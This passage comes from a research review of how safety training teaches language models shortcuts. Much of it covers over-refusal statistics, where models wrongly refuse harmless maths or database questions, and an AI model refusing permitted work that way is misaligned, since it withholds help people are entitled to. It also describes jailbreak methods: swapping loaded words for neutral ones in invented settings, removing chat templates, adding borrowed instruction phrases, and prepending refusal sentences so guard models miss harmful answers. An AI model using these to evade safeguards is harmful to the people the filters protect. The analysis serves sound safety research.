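GPT-4o also wrote three versions of each remnant. The closest kept every person, object and action but changed the wording. The next could drop one of these elements, and the most distant could drop any number of them. "How do I arrange a visit?" would be a distant version of the garden question.

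The researchers trained the modified Llama 3 model to minimise

L = α × (loss on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests).

When α is 1, the model trains only on refusals. When α is 0.2, most of the training weight is on helpful answers to harmless requests. The table shows how often the model refused the remnants.

| Version of the remnant | Before training | Refusals only (α = 1) | With harmless data (α = 0.2) |
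|---|---|---|---|
| Remnant as extracted | 3.63% | 100.00% | 71.37% |
| Same content, new words | 3.23% | 100.00% | 70.56% |
| One element may be missing | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Any elements may be missing | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The rise from 3.63% to 100% is weak evidence about remnants, because a model trained only to refuse may refuse every request. This model also refused 96% of the most distant versions.

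The results with harmless data are more informative. Refusals fell from 71.37% to 45.38% as the requests became less like the training data, so the model wasn't simply refusing everything. Changing only the words made almost no difference, so the cue can't have been the exact wording. Refusals depended more on how many of the original people, objects and actions remained. This shortcut is broader than an opening word because it depends on a harmless subject or situation that accompanied harm in training.

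Some of the fall may occur because vaguer requests can also sound milder. The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama 2, using refusals that followed a short compliant opening. Before this training, Llama 2 already refused 22.18% of the extracted remnants but only 3.21% of the most distant versions. Training with harmless data raised these rates by 45 and 29 percentage points, to 66.94% and 31.73%. The effect of training therefore still weakened with distance, but by less than the difference between the final rates.

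Xue and colleagues also compared the model's activations for ordinary harmless questions with those for the remnants. Activations were more similar to the remnants' when the model refused a question than when it answered. They came from Llama 2 trained only on refusals, at the last position in the prompt, just before the answer begins. By then, the activations may reflect that the model is about to refuse, which would make any two refused requests look alike. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the remnants caused the model to refuse harmless questions.

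### Matched harmless examples

If a model has learned to associate harmless phrases with refusal, training it to answer requests that contain them should weaken the association. Xue and colleagues made 248 harmless training examples from the remnants and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers.

The next table gives refusal rates for the modified Llama 3 model. The first two columns cover JailbreakBench's harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, and the last covers GSM8K. Reinforcement learning here rewarded answers according to a rule instead of training the model to imitate written refusals.

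| Training | Harmful requests | Harmless counterparts | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Imitation, Alpaca | 100% | 96% | 95.75% |
| Imitation, matched examples | 97% | 56% | 0.99% |
| Reinforcement learning, Alpaca | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, matched examples | 95% | 18% | 0% |

The model trained by imitation with Alpaca data refused almost every request in both JailbreakBench sets, so it had barely learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones on related subjects. With the matched examples, the gap in refusal rates between the harmful and harmless sets widened from 4 to 41 percentage points. Reinforcement learning produced a gap of 33 points with Alpaca and 77 with the matched examples.

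Xue and colleagues suggest that the refusals happen because technical subjects contain words such as "inject" and "drop", which sound dangerous in some contexts and harmless in others. That might explain refusals of database questions, but not of school maths problems. The model may instead have learned to answer requests in Alpaca's style and refuse anything unlike it. The matched examples would make that rule useless, because harmless and harmful requests would have nearly the same style. This explanation is untested, and it may not apply to every model. Qwen 2.5, trained by imitation in the same way with Alpaca data, refused only 30.4% of the maths problems.

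Another comparison suggests that the harmless training examples' closeness to the harmful requests mattered more than their number. When the researchers made these examples from the original remnants, the model refused 21.11% of the ordinary questions in a set called Koala. It refused 54.56% when they used versions of the remnants with one element missing, and 60.34% when they used the most distant versions. The rate with Alpaca's much larger collection was similar, at 57.22%.

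The remedy also made the model comply with more harmful requests. On SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 unsafe requests, attack success rates after imitation training were 7.95% with the matched examples and 1.36% with Alpaca. After reinforcement learning, they were 25.33% and 8.22%. The paper claims that wrongful refusals fell below their level before training, but after imitation training the model refused 21.11% of the Koala questions, up from 5% before training.

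Xue and colleagues measured both errors by keyword matching, which probably makes some of the attack rates too high. The harmful requests given to Llama 3 were also plainly worded. For the two-by-two test, the study covers harmless requests with more or less of the cue and harmful requests with it, but not harmful requests without it, so it doesn't show whether the matched examples would help against a reworded attack.

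### Loaded words in safety benchmarks

Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, studied harmful requests with and without loaded words. They examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests that researchers often use to measure safety. The most frequent expressions in these sets include "steal" and "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter call such expressions "triggering cues" and argue that real attackers rarely announce their intentions this way.

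Many AdvBench requests are also near-copies of one another. Golchin and Wetter converted each request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Over 45% of the 520 requests had a similarity of at least 0.95 to another request. At the looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of GSM8K maths problems. Short commands on a few subjects will naturally resemble each other more than maths word problems do, but a model that recognises one common phrasing could still pass a large part of AdvBench.

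To test whether the loaded words cause refusals, the researchers had GPT-5.1 replace them with neutral expressions and move each request from the real world to an invented setting. The rewrites were meant to keep the original intent and details. They covered 207 AdvBench requests and all 200 from HarmBench, which remained after the researchers removed near-copies. In a separate step, GPT-5.1 rated how harmful each answer was, given the original intent, and whether its details would work in the real world. A rewritten request counted as a success only if the answer was both harmful and practical.

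The table gives attack success rates for six of the ten models, with a single rewrite of each request.

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, rewritten | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
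| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |

Averaged over all ten models, attack success on AdvBench was 3.86% with the original requests and 87.54% with the rewritten ones. On HarmBench, the rewriting raised it from 10.55% to 79.10%. It worked equally well on StrongREJECT, which the researchers had not used to design the method, raising success from 3.54% to 88.06%. When they let GPT-5.1 revise failed attempts, success reached at least 90% on every model within a few rounds. Where they could adjust the amount of reasoning, they ran the models with little or none, so the results don't show how the same models would respond after reasoning at length.

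The loaded words may not account for all of these very large effects. The rewriting also changed the setting, and an invented setting can act as a jailbreak by itself. Wang and colleagues found that most successful attacks by PAIR relied on invented roles or scenarios. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, by contrast, found that ordinary paraphrases succeeded only 2.2% of the time on GPT-4o. Those paraphrases may have kept most of the loaded words, so they don't show whether changing the words or changing the setting matters more. Golchin and Wetter could find out by changing each separately.

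A further difficulty is that loaded words often express the intent. Someone who asks how to steal a gnome has said what they want to do, but someone who asks how to collect one from a garden after dark may own it. The judge in this study knew the original intent, while the tested models saw only the rewritten request. Some of the models' responses may therefore have been reasonable answers to an ambiguous question, even if a thief could use them. People who had not seen the originals could rate the rewritten requests to show how often this happened.

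The judge seems fairly good, but its rate of agreement with experts is weak evidence of how well it recognises safe answers. On 100 answers, it agreed with the majority of three experts 90% of the time about safety and 94% of the time about practicality. Harmful answers were much more common than safe ones among the responses to rewritten requests, however, and if 88% of the answers in a sample are harmful, a judge that calls every answer harmful will be right 88% of the time.

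This study covers only the two harmful cells of the two-by-two test. Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse mostly because of loaded words rather than malicious intent. To support that conclusion, they would also need to test harmless requests that contain the same words, such as a request to summarise a novel about someone who steals a painting without getting caught. If models answered those normally, the words alone could not be setting off the refusals. Either way, the original benchmark scores would still be useful, because some people do ask for harmful help bluntly.

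### Whether wrongful refusals and missed attacks share a cause

A shortcut can produce both errors, but a model that is simply too cautious or too permissive will also make one of them. The earlier logistic example, with score f = ac + bh, can separate these explanations. As before, c and h are +1 when the cue and the harm are present and −1 when they are absent, but the model now refuses if f is above an adjustable threshold. Suppose it relies more on the cue than on harm, with a = 3 and b = 1.

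| Requests | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | −2 |
| Harmless | 2 | −4 |

With a threshold of 0, the model refuses harmless requests that contain the cue and answers harmful ones that lack it. Lowering the threshold below −2 would stop the missed attacks but not the wrongful refusals, and raising it to 2 would do the reverse. No threshold corrects both, because the harmless request with the cue scores higher than the harmful request without it. The model has to give more weight to harm. For example, with a = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 0 sorts all four kinds of request correctly.

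The fine-tuned LLaVA model refused 91.8% of harmless requests but only 70.1% of harmful ones when each type had its own misleading opening. Making the model more or less cautious would probably have reduced one error but increased the other. Both errors appeared after the same fine-tuning, which is the best evidence that they had a common cause.

Other repairs look more like a change in the model's threshold for refusal. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests, the past-tense attack stopped working, but the model refused many more borderline requests. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, replacing the closest harmless examples with those missing an element reduced attack success on SORRY-Bench from 7.95% to 3.46% and more than doubled refusals of Koala questions. Replacing Alpaca with their matched examples had the opposite effects, but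 the wider gap between harmful and harmless JailbreakBench requests suggests that the model also became better at telling them apart. Yeo and colleagues' intent training reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones in two of three models, as one would expect if the models relied more on what the user wanted.

The errors can also have separate causes. A developer may choose a strict policy and train a model to refuse borderline requests whatever their wording. Or a model may detect the harm in a role-play request and still answer because it has learned to follow instructions. Such a model might never refuse a question about blowing up a balloon. Training it on matched examples that weaken the link between words and refusal would do little to stop the role-play attack.

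## Chat format, writing style and sentence structure

A loaded word such as "steal" is some evidence of what a user wants, but a request can also contain cues that have almost nothing to do with its purpose, such as the hidden markers a chat program puts around each message, an instruction to answer in a list, or the order of nouns and verbs.

A model may learn from safety data to associate one of these cues with refusal, in which case an attacker can succeed by leaving the cue out. It may also learn to associate a cue with compliance from instruction data, the much larger collections of ordinary requests and helpful answers, and an attacker can then succeed by adding that cue.

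### Refusal without the chat template

A language model receives a conversation as one string of text. To separate the speakers, the chat program inserts markers that open and close the user's turn and open the model's reply. Developers call this layout a chat template, which is unrelated to a jailbreak template. App users normally can't remove the chat template, but anyone running an open-weight model can.

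Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatBug*, sent the 520 AdvBench requests to models from 2023 and 2024 with the chat template intact, missing or replaced. The table gives attack success rates, measured with the guard model Llama Guard 2.

| Model | Own template | No template | OpenAI's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 9.0% |
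| Vicuna 7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 37.9% |

Removing the chat template made all four models less safe. But Llama 3 refused almost everything in a template other than its own, and Mistral refused more often in such a template than in its own, so these two models' refusals did not depend on the exact markers.

It is doubtful that a model's dependence on the chat template for refusal counts as a shortcut. In ordinary chat training, the template surrounds harmful and harmless requests alike, so the model can't use it to tell which ones to refuse. The template does distinguish chats from the plain text of pretraining, which the model learned to continue. Without the template, the model may go back to continuing text and lose refusal along with the rest of its behaviour as an assistant.

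Jiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Vicuna to withstand such attacks. After 20 passes through the data, the attacks' success rate without a template was 0%. But the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation, had fallen from 6.28 to 6.02. After only five passes, the attacks' success rate was 2.6% without a template and 33.3% with OpenAI's.

### How safety training changes the dependence

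*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the dependence before and after safety training in reasoning models, whose templates can also include an instruction to reason and a marker where the reasoning begins.

The researchers compared attack success with and without the template on three sets of harmful prompts: 250 generated jailbreaks, 313 requests disguised by PAIR or by persuasion, and 370 requests from real conversations. The template gap is the average percentage-point increase in attack success when the template is missing.

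| Model | Before safety training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 1.22 | 12.83 | 6.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | −1.29 | 7.55 | 11.65 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.75 | 15.81 | 13.46 |

Safety training widened the gap in the two DeepSeek models, but Qwen3 already had one of about the same size. These gaps are averages, and they vary a lot between the three sets. Before training, the 14B model's gap ranged from −13 to +12 points.

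The models kept most of what they had learned when the template was removed. Supervised fine-tuning cut attack success on the 7B model from 53.6% to 9.8% with the template and from 54.8% to 22.6% without it.

One published example fits the idea that a model continues the user's text when the chat template is missing. In it, a safety-trained model refuses a shop owner's request for fake reviews when the template is present. Without the template, the model's reasoning starts in the shop owner's voice, with worries about whether the reviews will get past spam filters, and the model then gives advice on writing them.

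Liu and colleagues don't report how often the model refuses harmless requests without the template. If it refused those less often too, the template would be a cue for refusal. If it answered them poorly or rambled, removing the template would have disrupted its behaviour more generally.

### The three phases

Liu and colleagues mainly used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each request, and a judge scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The researchers tracked four quantities during training and divided the run into three phases.

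| Training steps | What they measured | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | Reward rises fast, over-refusal rises, the template gap widens | The model relies on the format |
| 40 to 100 | The gap narrows, over-refusal keeps rising, reward is near its maximum | The model shifts to sensitive keywords |
| After 100 | Reward levels off near 1, the policy-gradient loss shrinks | Gradient starvation stops further learning |

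The curves in the middle column show measured over-refusal, but something other than reliance on keywords could have caused it. Over-refusal would also rise if the model became more cautious about every sensitive subject, regardless of wording. The standard training runs apparently contained only harmful requests, since the paper mentions no harmless ones except those made for its own remedy. In such a run, a model can earn the full reward by refusing everything, without relying on keywords.

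The shrinking loss is also ambiguous. The model can learn from the differences between its four answers' scores if they are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0.75, but not if all four are 1. All four can score 1 whether the model refuses because of a keyword or because it has recognised the harm, so the shrinking loss shows only that the model has mastered the training task.

Liu and colleagues add a mathematical argument that they call heuristic. It uses a linear model in which the shortcut barely varies and the correct response is nearly always the same refusal. Under those assumptions, a constant tendency to refuse is enough to remove the error, so the argument explains blanket caution at least as well as it explains reliance on keywords.

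To test the second phase, the researchers could save the model at steps 40 and 100. They could then give both copies harmful requests containing sensitive words, harmless requests containing the same words, and harmless requests on the same subjects without those words.

### Scoring the words in a request

The remedy for keywords starts by finding the words that most affect a refusal. Liu and colleagues take a harmful request and a refusal the model has written, including its reasoning. They replace one token of the request (a word or part of a word) with a neutral mask and measure how much the probability of the refusal changes:

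S(x) = | (1/n) Σ [ln p(yₜ | request with x masked) − ln p(yₜ | full request)] |

Here x is the masked token, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the final refusal, and p is the probability of each refusal token given the reasoning and the refusal tokens before it. The reasoning stays the same throughout.

Suppose the request is "How do I steal a gnome?" and the refusal has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Masking "steal" lowers them to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Their logarithms change by −1.10, −0.69 and −0.41, an average of −0.73, so "steal" scores 0.73. If masking "gnome" lowers only the middle probability, to 0.72, "gnome" scores about 0.04.

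The researchers average the score over three formats: the bare request, the request with chat markers, and the request with both chat markers and the instruction to reason. If "steal" scored 0.73, 0.60 and 0.50, its final score would be 0.61. Averaging removes some effects specific to one format. In one example, the opening word "Imagine" scored very high in the bare format but not in the others.

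A word such as "steal" can score high because it expresses the harm itself, so a high score doesn't show that a word is a misleading cue. Because the score is an absolute value, it is also high for any word whose removal makes refusal more likely. The reasoning already leads to a refusal, so the score captures only the influence a word still has after that reasoning. In a published example about insider trading, the highest-scoring tokens included "Begin", "prices" and a fragment of "windfalls", none of which sounds dangerous.

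### Two remedies

The first remedy adds harmless requests that contain the high-scoring words. Liu and colleagues take up to 15 tokens, and at most half the total, from each harmful request and have GPT-4o write a harmless request that includes them. For the gnome request, it might write "How do garden centres make gnomes harder to steal?" Another model writes a helpful answer. Unlike Xue and colleagues' matched examples, these requests keep the sensitive words and change the purpose.

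For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers combined 1,000 harmful requests with 627 harmless ones. In reinforcement learning, an answer to a harmless request earns half the reward for being helpful and half for recognising that the request is safe but might look risky. The reward therefore still favours detecting the sensitive words.

The second remedy hides the template. During training, the researchers block the model's attention to the template's markers and train it to produce the same response as before. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss becomes

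L = L(response, template visible) + 0.5 × L(response, template hidden).

If a refusal has a loss of 0.1 with the template visible and 1.2 with it hidden, the total is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.7, of which 0.6 comes from the loss with the template hidden. In reinforcement learning, the extra term applies only to responses the judge scored above 0.8.

This is a form of consistency training, but the supervised version applies the extra term only to harmful requests. A model could satisfy that term by refusing every request that arrives without a chat template, which is another reason to test harmless requests without one.

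### What the remedies changed

The next table compares standard training with the same training plus both remedies. Attack success is calculated from the reported defence rates, and over-refusal is the average for three sets of harmless requests. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is an older reinforcement-learning method. The 1.7B figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Model and training | Attack success, with template | Attack success, without template | Over-refusal |
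|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, supervised | 14.7% → 14.8% | 38.5% → 26.7% | 34.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 5.2% → 11.9% | 21.0% → 24.8% | 43.0% → 27.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, supervised | 9.8% → 13.9% | 22.6% → 17.5% | 48.7% → 33.7% |
| DeepSeek 14B, supervised | 4.6% → 11.4% | 12.2% → 15.3% | 45.0% → 22.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 0.5% → 1.7% | 13.9% → 7.1% | 34.0% → 18.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B, GRPO | 0.1% → 2.9% | 6.6% → 6.6% | 74.3% → 31.0% |
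| DeepSeek 14B, GRPO | 0.5% → 5.0% | 12.1% → 8.7% | 42.3% → 20.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B, PPO | 1.8% → 5.3% | 19.2% → 11.0% | 79.3% → 34.7% |

The remedies reduced over-refusal in every case, often by half. Their effect on template dependence is less impressive than the paper's headline figures, which give the reduction in the gap between attack success with and without the template. That gap can shrink because the model becomes safer without the template or less safe with it. For the 7B model trained with GRPO, Liu and colleagues report a 44% smaller gap, but attack success without the template stayed at 6.6%. In two of the four supervised comparisons, the remedies made the model less safe both with and without the template.

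Testing each remedy separately on the 7B model gives a clearer picture.

| GRPO training | Attack success, with template | Attack success, without template | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 6.6% | 74.3% |
| With harmless requests only | 1.6% | 14.5% | 28.7% |
| With hidden template only | 0.7% | 3.4% | 70.0% |
| With both | 2.9% | 6.6% | 31.0% |

Hiding the template made the model safer when the template was missing, but barely affected over-refusal. Adding the harmless requests greatly reduced over-refusal but more than doubled attack success without the template. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a shift from relying on keywords to relying on format, so removing one shortcut may strengthen another. A general drop in caution could have a similar effect if the model was already closer to answering without the template.

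The sensitivity score may also matter less than the harmless examples themselves. In supervised training of the 7B model, examples built from randomly chosen words reduced over-refusal from 48.7% to 35.3%, while examples built from high-scoring words reduced it to 28.0%. The random words came from the harmful requests too and could make up half of a short one, so they must often have included the sensitive words. With the template present, attacks also succeeded less often after training with high-scoring words (14.1%) than with random ones (19.8%).

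Three other safety-training methods for reasoning models gave different trade-offs on the 7B model. RealSafe-R1 allowed 3.3% of attacks with the template but refused 69.0% of harmless requests. TARS refused 12.3% of harmless requests but allowed 21.0% of attacks. STAR-1 refused about as many harmless requests as the supervised version of the new method (35.0% against 33.7%) and was safer with the template, but it allowed more attacks without the template (24.7% against 17.5%). Using both remedies together also preserved more of the model's other abilities than plain GRPO did. The model averaged 67.7% on four tests of maths, knowledge and coding before safety training, 63.9% after GRPO and 65.8% with both remedies.

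Liu and colleagues tested the keyword explanation more directly with 150 harmful prompts and 150 harmless requests built from the same sensitive words. The GRPO model withstood 98.7% of the harmful prompts but also refused 94.7% of the harmless requests. The model with the remedies withstood 98.0% and refused 32.7%. The GRPO model wasn't refusing everything, because it still solved 91.8% of a set of maths problems, but it may have been reacting to the subject of the requests instead of particular words. The model with the remedies had an advantage in this test because it had trained on harmless requests made by the same procedure. But wrongful refusals on the independent XSTest set also fell, from 70% to 29%, so the improvement wasn't limited to that kind of request.

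The remedies also helped against unfamiliar attacks. On 100 AdvBench requests, PAIR's success rate against the supervised model fell from 30% to 14%, and the success rate of an optimised-string attack against the GRPO model fell from 16% to 5%. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model does not rely on other shortcuts. That conclusion is too strong, because a model can resist three attacks and still depend on a cue that none of them removes.

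### Styles that accompany helpful answers

Instruction data can create the opposite problem. If thousands of harmless training requests ask for lists and all get helpful answers, a model may become more likely to comply whenever someone asks for a list. Many harmful requests in safety benchmarks use style patterns like this, as in "Create a list of ways to steal gnomes."

Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, collected 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and had GPT-4o reduce each to its core without adding any words. The gnome request might become "ways to steal gnomes". They sent both versions to 36 models. Attack success was higher for the full requests than for the shortened ones on 32 of the 36, and the overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0002). Mistral's models showed the largest increases, while Gemma and Llama models showed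 small increases or even decreases.

The comparison changes the request as well as the style. A bare phrase doesn't ask for anything, so a model might reasonably define it or ask what the user wants. One Mistral model refused a phrase naming a class of chemical weapons but complied when asked to list them, although the second prompt is a clearer request. Xiao and colleagues found the same effect in a separate experiment with artificial style patterns, which makes it less likely that odd phrasing alone explains the result.

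They examined two possible causes. One was attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each token of the prompt. Models that attended more to the style pattern than to the harmful core tended to show larger increases, with a rank correlation of 0.456. But models from the same family behaved alike, with Mistral high and Gemma low on both measures, so the correlation rests on fewer independent cases than there are models. It also did not hold on two of the seven benchmarks.

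OLMo is a family of models whose training data are public. Style patterns that raised attack success shared more two-word sequences with OLMo's instruction data than patterns that did not raise it. This is consistent with instruction data teaching models to associate those patterns with compliance. But common patterns may also be the clearest ways to ask for something, and a correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

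### Fine-tuning on lists and poems

Xiao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment provides better evidence because they controlled the style themselves. They took 1,000 harmless instructions and made several versions of each. Some versions asked for a list or a poem, at the start or end of the instruction, while others kept the original style or had no style pattern. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version and tested the resulting models on the harmful requests, rewritten in the same ways.

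All the fine-tuning made the model less safe, even though none of the training instructions were harmful. Attack success rose especially sharply when the training and test styles matched. Mixing in more instructions without a style pattern largely prevented this, and it made little difference whether the pattern came first or last. Training on lists did the most damage overall, some of which spread to other styles, while training on the original, varied instructions did the least.

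Because the underlying instructions were the same, the style must have caused most of the difference between the models. The model may have learned to treat list requests as safe, or it may have become so inclined to write lists that this outweighed its tendency to refuse, as in Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives. The result therefore doesn't show that the model stopped detecting harm. If the style has become a general cue for compliance, the model should also refuse fewer harmless borderline requests in that style.

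Users ask for these styles in the model's answer. The adversarial poetry experiments put the request itself into verse, so a model's training in writing poems may not explain how it responds to such requests.

### SafeStyle

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, SafeStyle, adds a few harmful requests with safe answers to the fine-tuning data and gives them the same style as the rest. For example, if the data contains 10,000 list requests, SafeStyle adds 50 harmful requests for lists. For data in mixed styles, the researchers extract common two-word sequences from the style patterns and have GPT-4o include some of them in the 50 examples.

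The table shows by how many percentage points fine-tuning changed Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate on requests in the training style. The middle column gives results with safety examples in their original, varied styles.

| Training style | No safety examples | Varied safety examples | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
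| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the style of safety examples to the training data mattered a lot for poems and legal documents but hardly at all for lists. It also added little on two real instruction data sets. After fine-tuning on one of them, Dolly, attack success rose by 41.6 points without safety examples but fell by 3.7 points with varied examples and by 4.5 with style-matched ones (SafeStyle). Ordinary safety examples may be varied enough when the training data already contain many styles.

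Fifty examples were enough, even though they made up only about 0.5% of the data, because Llama already refused most harmful requests and the examples just had to preserve what it had learned.

The opposite risk is that the model learns to refuse lists. The thousands of harmless list requests in the data should prevent this, and the utility results suggest that it did not happen. When the researchers asked the model ordinary questions in list form and compared its answers with GPT-4o's, its win rate rose by 7.0 points after SafeStyle training and by 8.6 points after training without safety examples. Frequent refusals would probably have lowered the win rate. But ordinary questions provide less evidence about how the model treats harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

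### Sentence patterns and subject areas

A model can also use a sentence's grammar as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) describes a sentence pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about geography usually follow one pattern in the training data, a model may recognise the topic from the pattern and pay too little attention to the meaning.

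The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples of facts from Wikipedia. They gave each subject area its own sentence pattern and kept the wording neutral, so a sentence might state only that Paris has a connection with France. They then tested the models on the same kinds of fact, using either the area's own pattern or one from another area.

The table gives the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter model. The examples are the paper's illustrations of each change, not sentences from the training set.

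| Version of the sentence | Illustration | Own area's pattern | Another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Where is Paris located?" | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | "Whereabouts is Paris situated?" | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | "Where is Paris undefined?" | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with new grammar | "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" | 84% | 50% |

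Replacing words with their opposites barely changed accuracy, while using another area's pattern cut it by more than half, so the model had clearly learned to rely on something other than the meaning of the sentence. The evidence that this was grammar is weaker. Random words with the right parts of speech reduced accuracy to 13%, so the pattern alone wasn't enough. The model still scored 84% on paraphrases that changed the grammar, and its accuracy again fell sharply when the paraphrases were of another area's sentences. Familiar phrasing may therefore have mattered as much as the order of the parts of speech.

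Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not fine-tuned. They treated a test item's grammatical pattern as belonging to the item's subject area if the model answered the original wording correctly, and as foreign to it otherwise. They then changed the wording and compared the two groups. On a test of classifying messages as positive or negative, GPT-4o's accuracy when words were replaced with synonyms was 69% for the first group and 36% for the second. But a model tends to do better on slight variations of questions it already got right, so this method would show a difference even without a link between grammar and subject. Shaib and colleagues caution that their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are speculative, because they can't confirm that those models were trained on the data in question.

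### Borrowed patterns and refusal

In a case study on refusal, Shaib and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests and added phrases from OLMo's instruction data. Some phrases came from maths tasks and others from chain-of-thought tasks, in which a model must explain its reasoning. The training data contains no refusals for the chain-of-thought tasks. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model refused 40% of the requests without an added phrase. The table gives its refusal rates with a phrase before or after the request.

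| Version of the phrase | Chain of thought, before | Chain of thought, after | Maths, before | Maths, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 2.5% | 12.9% | 48.1% | 65.2% |
| Synonyms | 35.7% | 38.2% | 25.1% | 66.2% |
| Antonyms | 19.5% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 49.4% |
| Random words | 21.5% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 50.5% |
| Paraphrase | 34.9% | 27.1% | 54.5% | 78.5% |

The drop to 2.5% shows that a phrase from harmless instruction data can almost eliminate refusals. It doesn't show that grammar is responsible, because the model refused 35.7% of the time when the phrase had the same sentence pattern but used synonyms. Maths phrases raised the refusal rate in eight of ten cases, although the paper describes their effect as a weaker reduction.

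The exact phrase also gives the model another task, which it might do instead of refusing, without giving a harmful answer. The table can't show how often this happened, but Shaib and colleagues give separate examples of harmful answers obtained with borrowed phrases.

Researchers could test whether the lack of refusals in the chain-of-thought data is the cause by adding harmful requests with refusals to those tasks, much as SafeStyle does for lists, and retraining the model. If the model then kept refusing harmful requests with both the borrowed phrase and new phrases that share its grammar, the sentence pattern would be a more convincing explanation.

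## Safety filters and prompt-injection defences

Many developers also screen a chatbot's traffic with a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Guard models give the cleanest test of the shortcut argument because they output a label, so researchers don't need a judge to decide whether an answer amounts to a refusal. Their training examples are also labelled, and some training sets are public, so anyone can count how often a cue appears with each label.

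### Refusals that hide harmful answers

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) made this count in *When Refusal Looks Safe* for two widely used training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train. Each example pairs a request with an answer, and the labels record whether the answer refuses and whether it is harmful. The table covers answers to harmful requests.

| Answer | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
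| Refuses, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

These labels are correct, because a plain refusal to help someone steal a gnome contains nothing harmful. But the data lacks counterexamples, such as an answer that begins "I can't help with that" and then explains how to take the gnome. Such answers are rare because developers often collect harmless answers from safety-trained models, which tend to refuse, and harmful answers from models without safety training.

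A guard model can fit all 21,286 WildGuardMix examples by treating any answer that contains a refusal as harmless and judging only the rest by their content. In GR-Train, 0.58% of the answers that contain a refusal are labelled harmful, which is few enough that a model could memorise them or learn little from them.

Feng and colleagues tested for this rule by adding a one-sentence refusal to harmful answers and leaving the rest unchanged. Their detection failure rate is the share of all harmful answers that a guard model originally flags but labels unharmful after at least one of three refusal sentences is added. If a guard model flags 70 of 100 harmful answers and changes its verdict on 30 of those, the rate is 30%. As a control, they added three other sentences, including one that names the capital of France.

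WildGuard, a guard model trained on WildGuardMix, had a failure rate of 37.72% when refusals were added to harmful answers and 0.71% when control sentences were added. It flagged only 67.38% of the harmful answers without these additions, so the refusals hid about 56% of the answers it had caught. One of the three refusal sentences alone produced the full 37.72%, so trying three sentences did not inflate the result.

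The next table gives the failure rates of all nine guard models when the added sentence came first. The last column shows the rate with refusals after Feng and colleagues applied a repair to seven of the models.

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal added | Control added | Refusal added, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% | 2.85% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% | 11.70% |
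| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% | 8.51% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% | 0.35% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Undisclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% | 0.35% |
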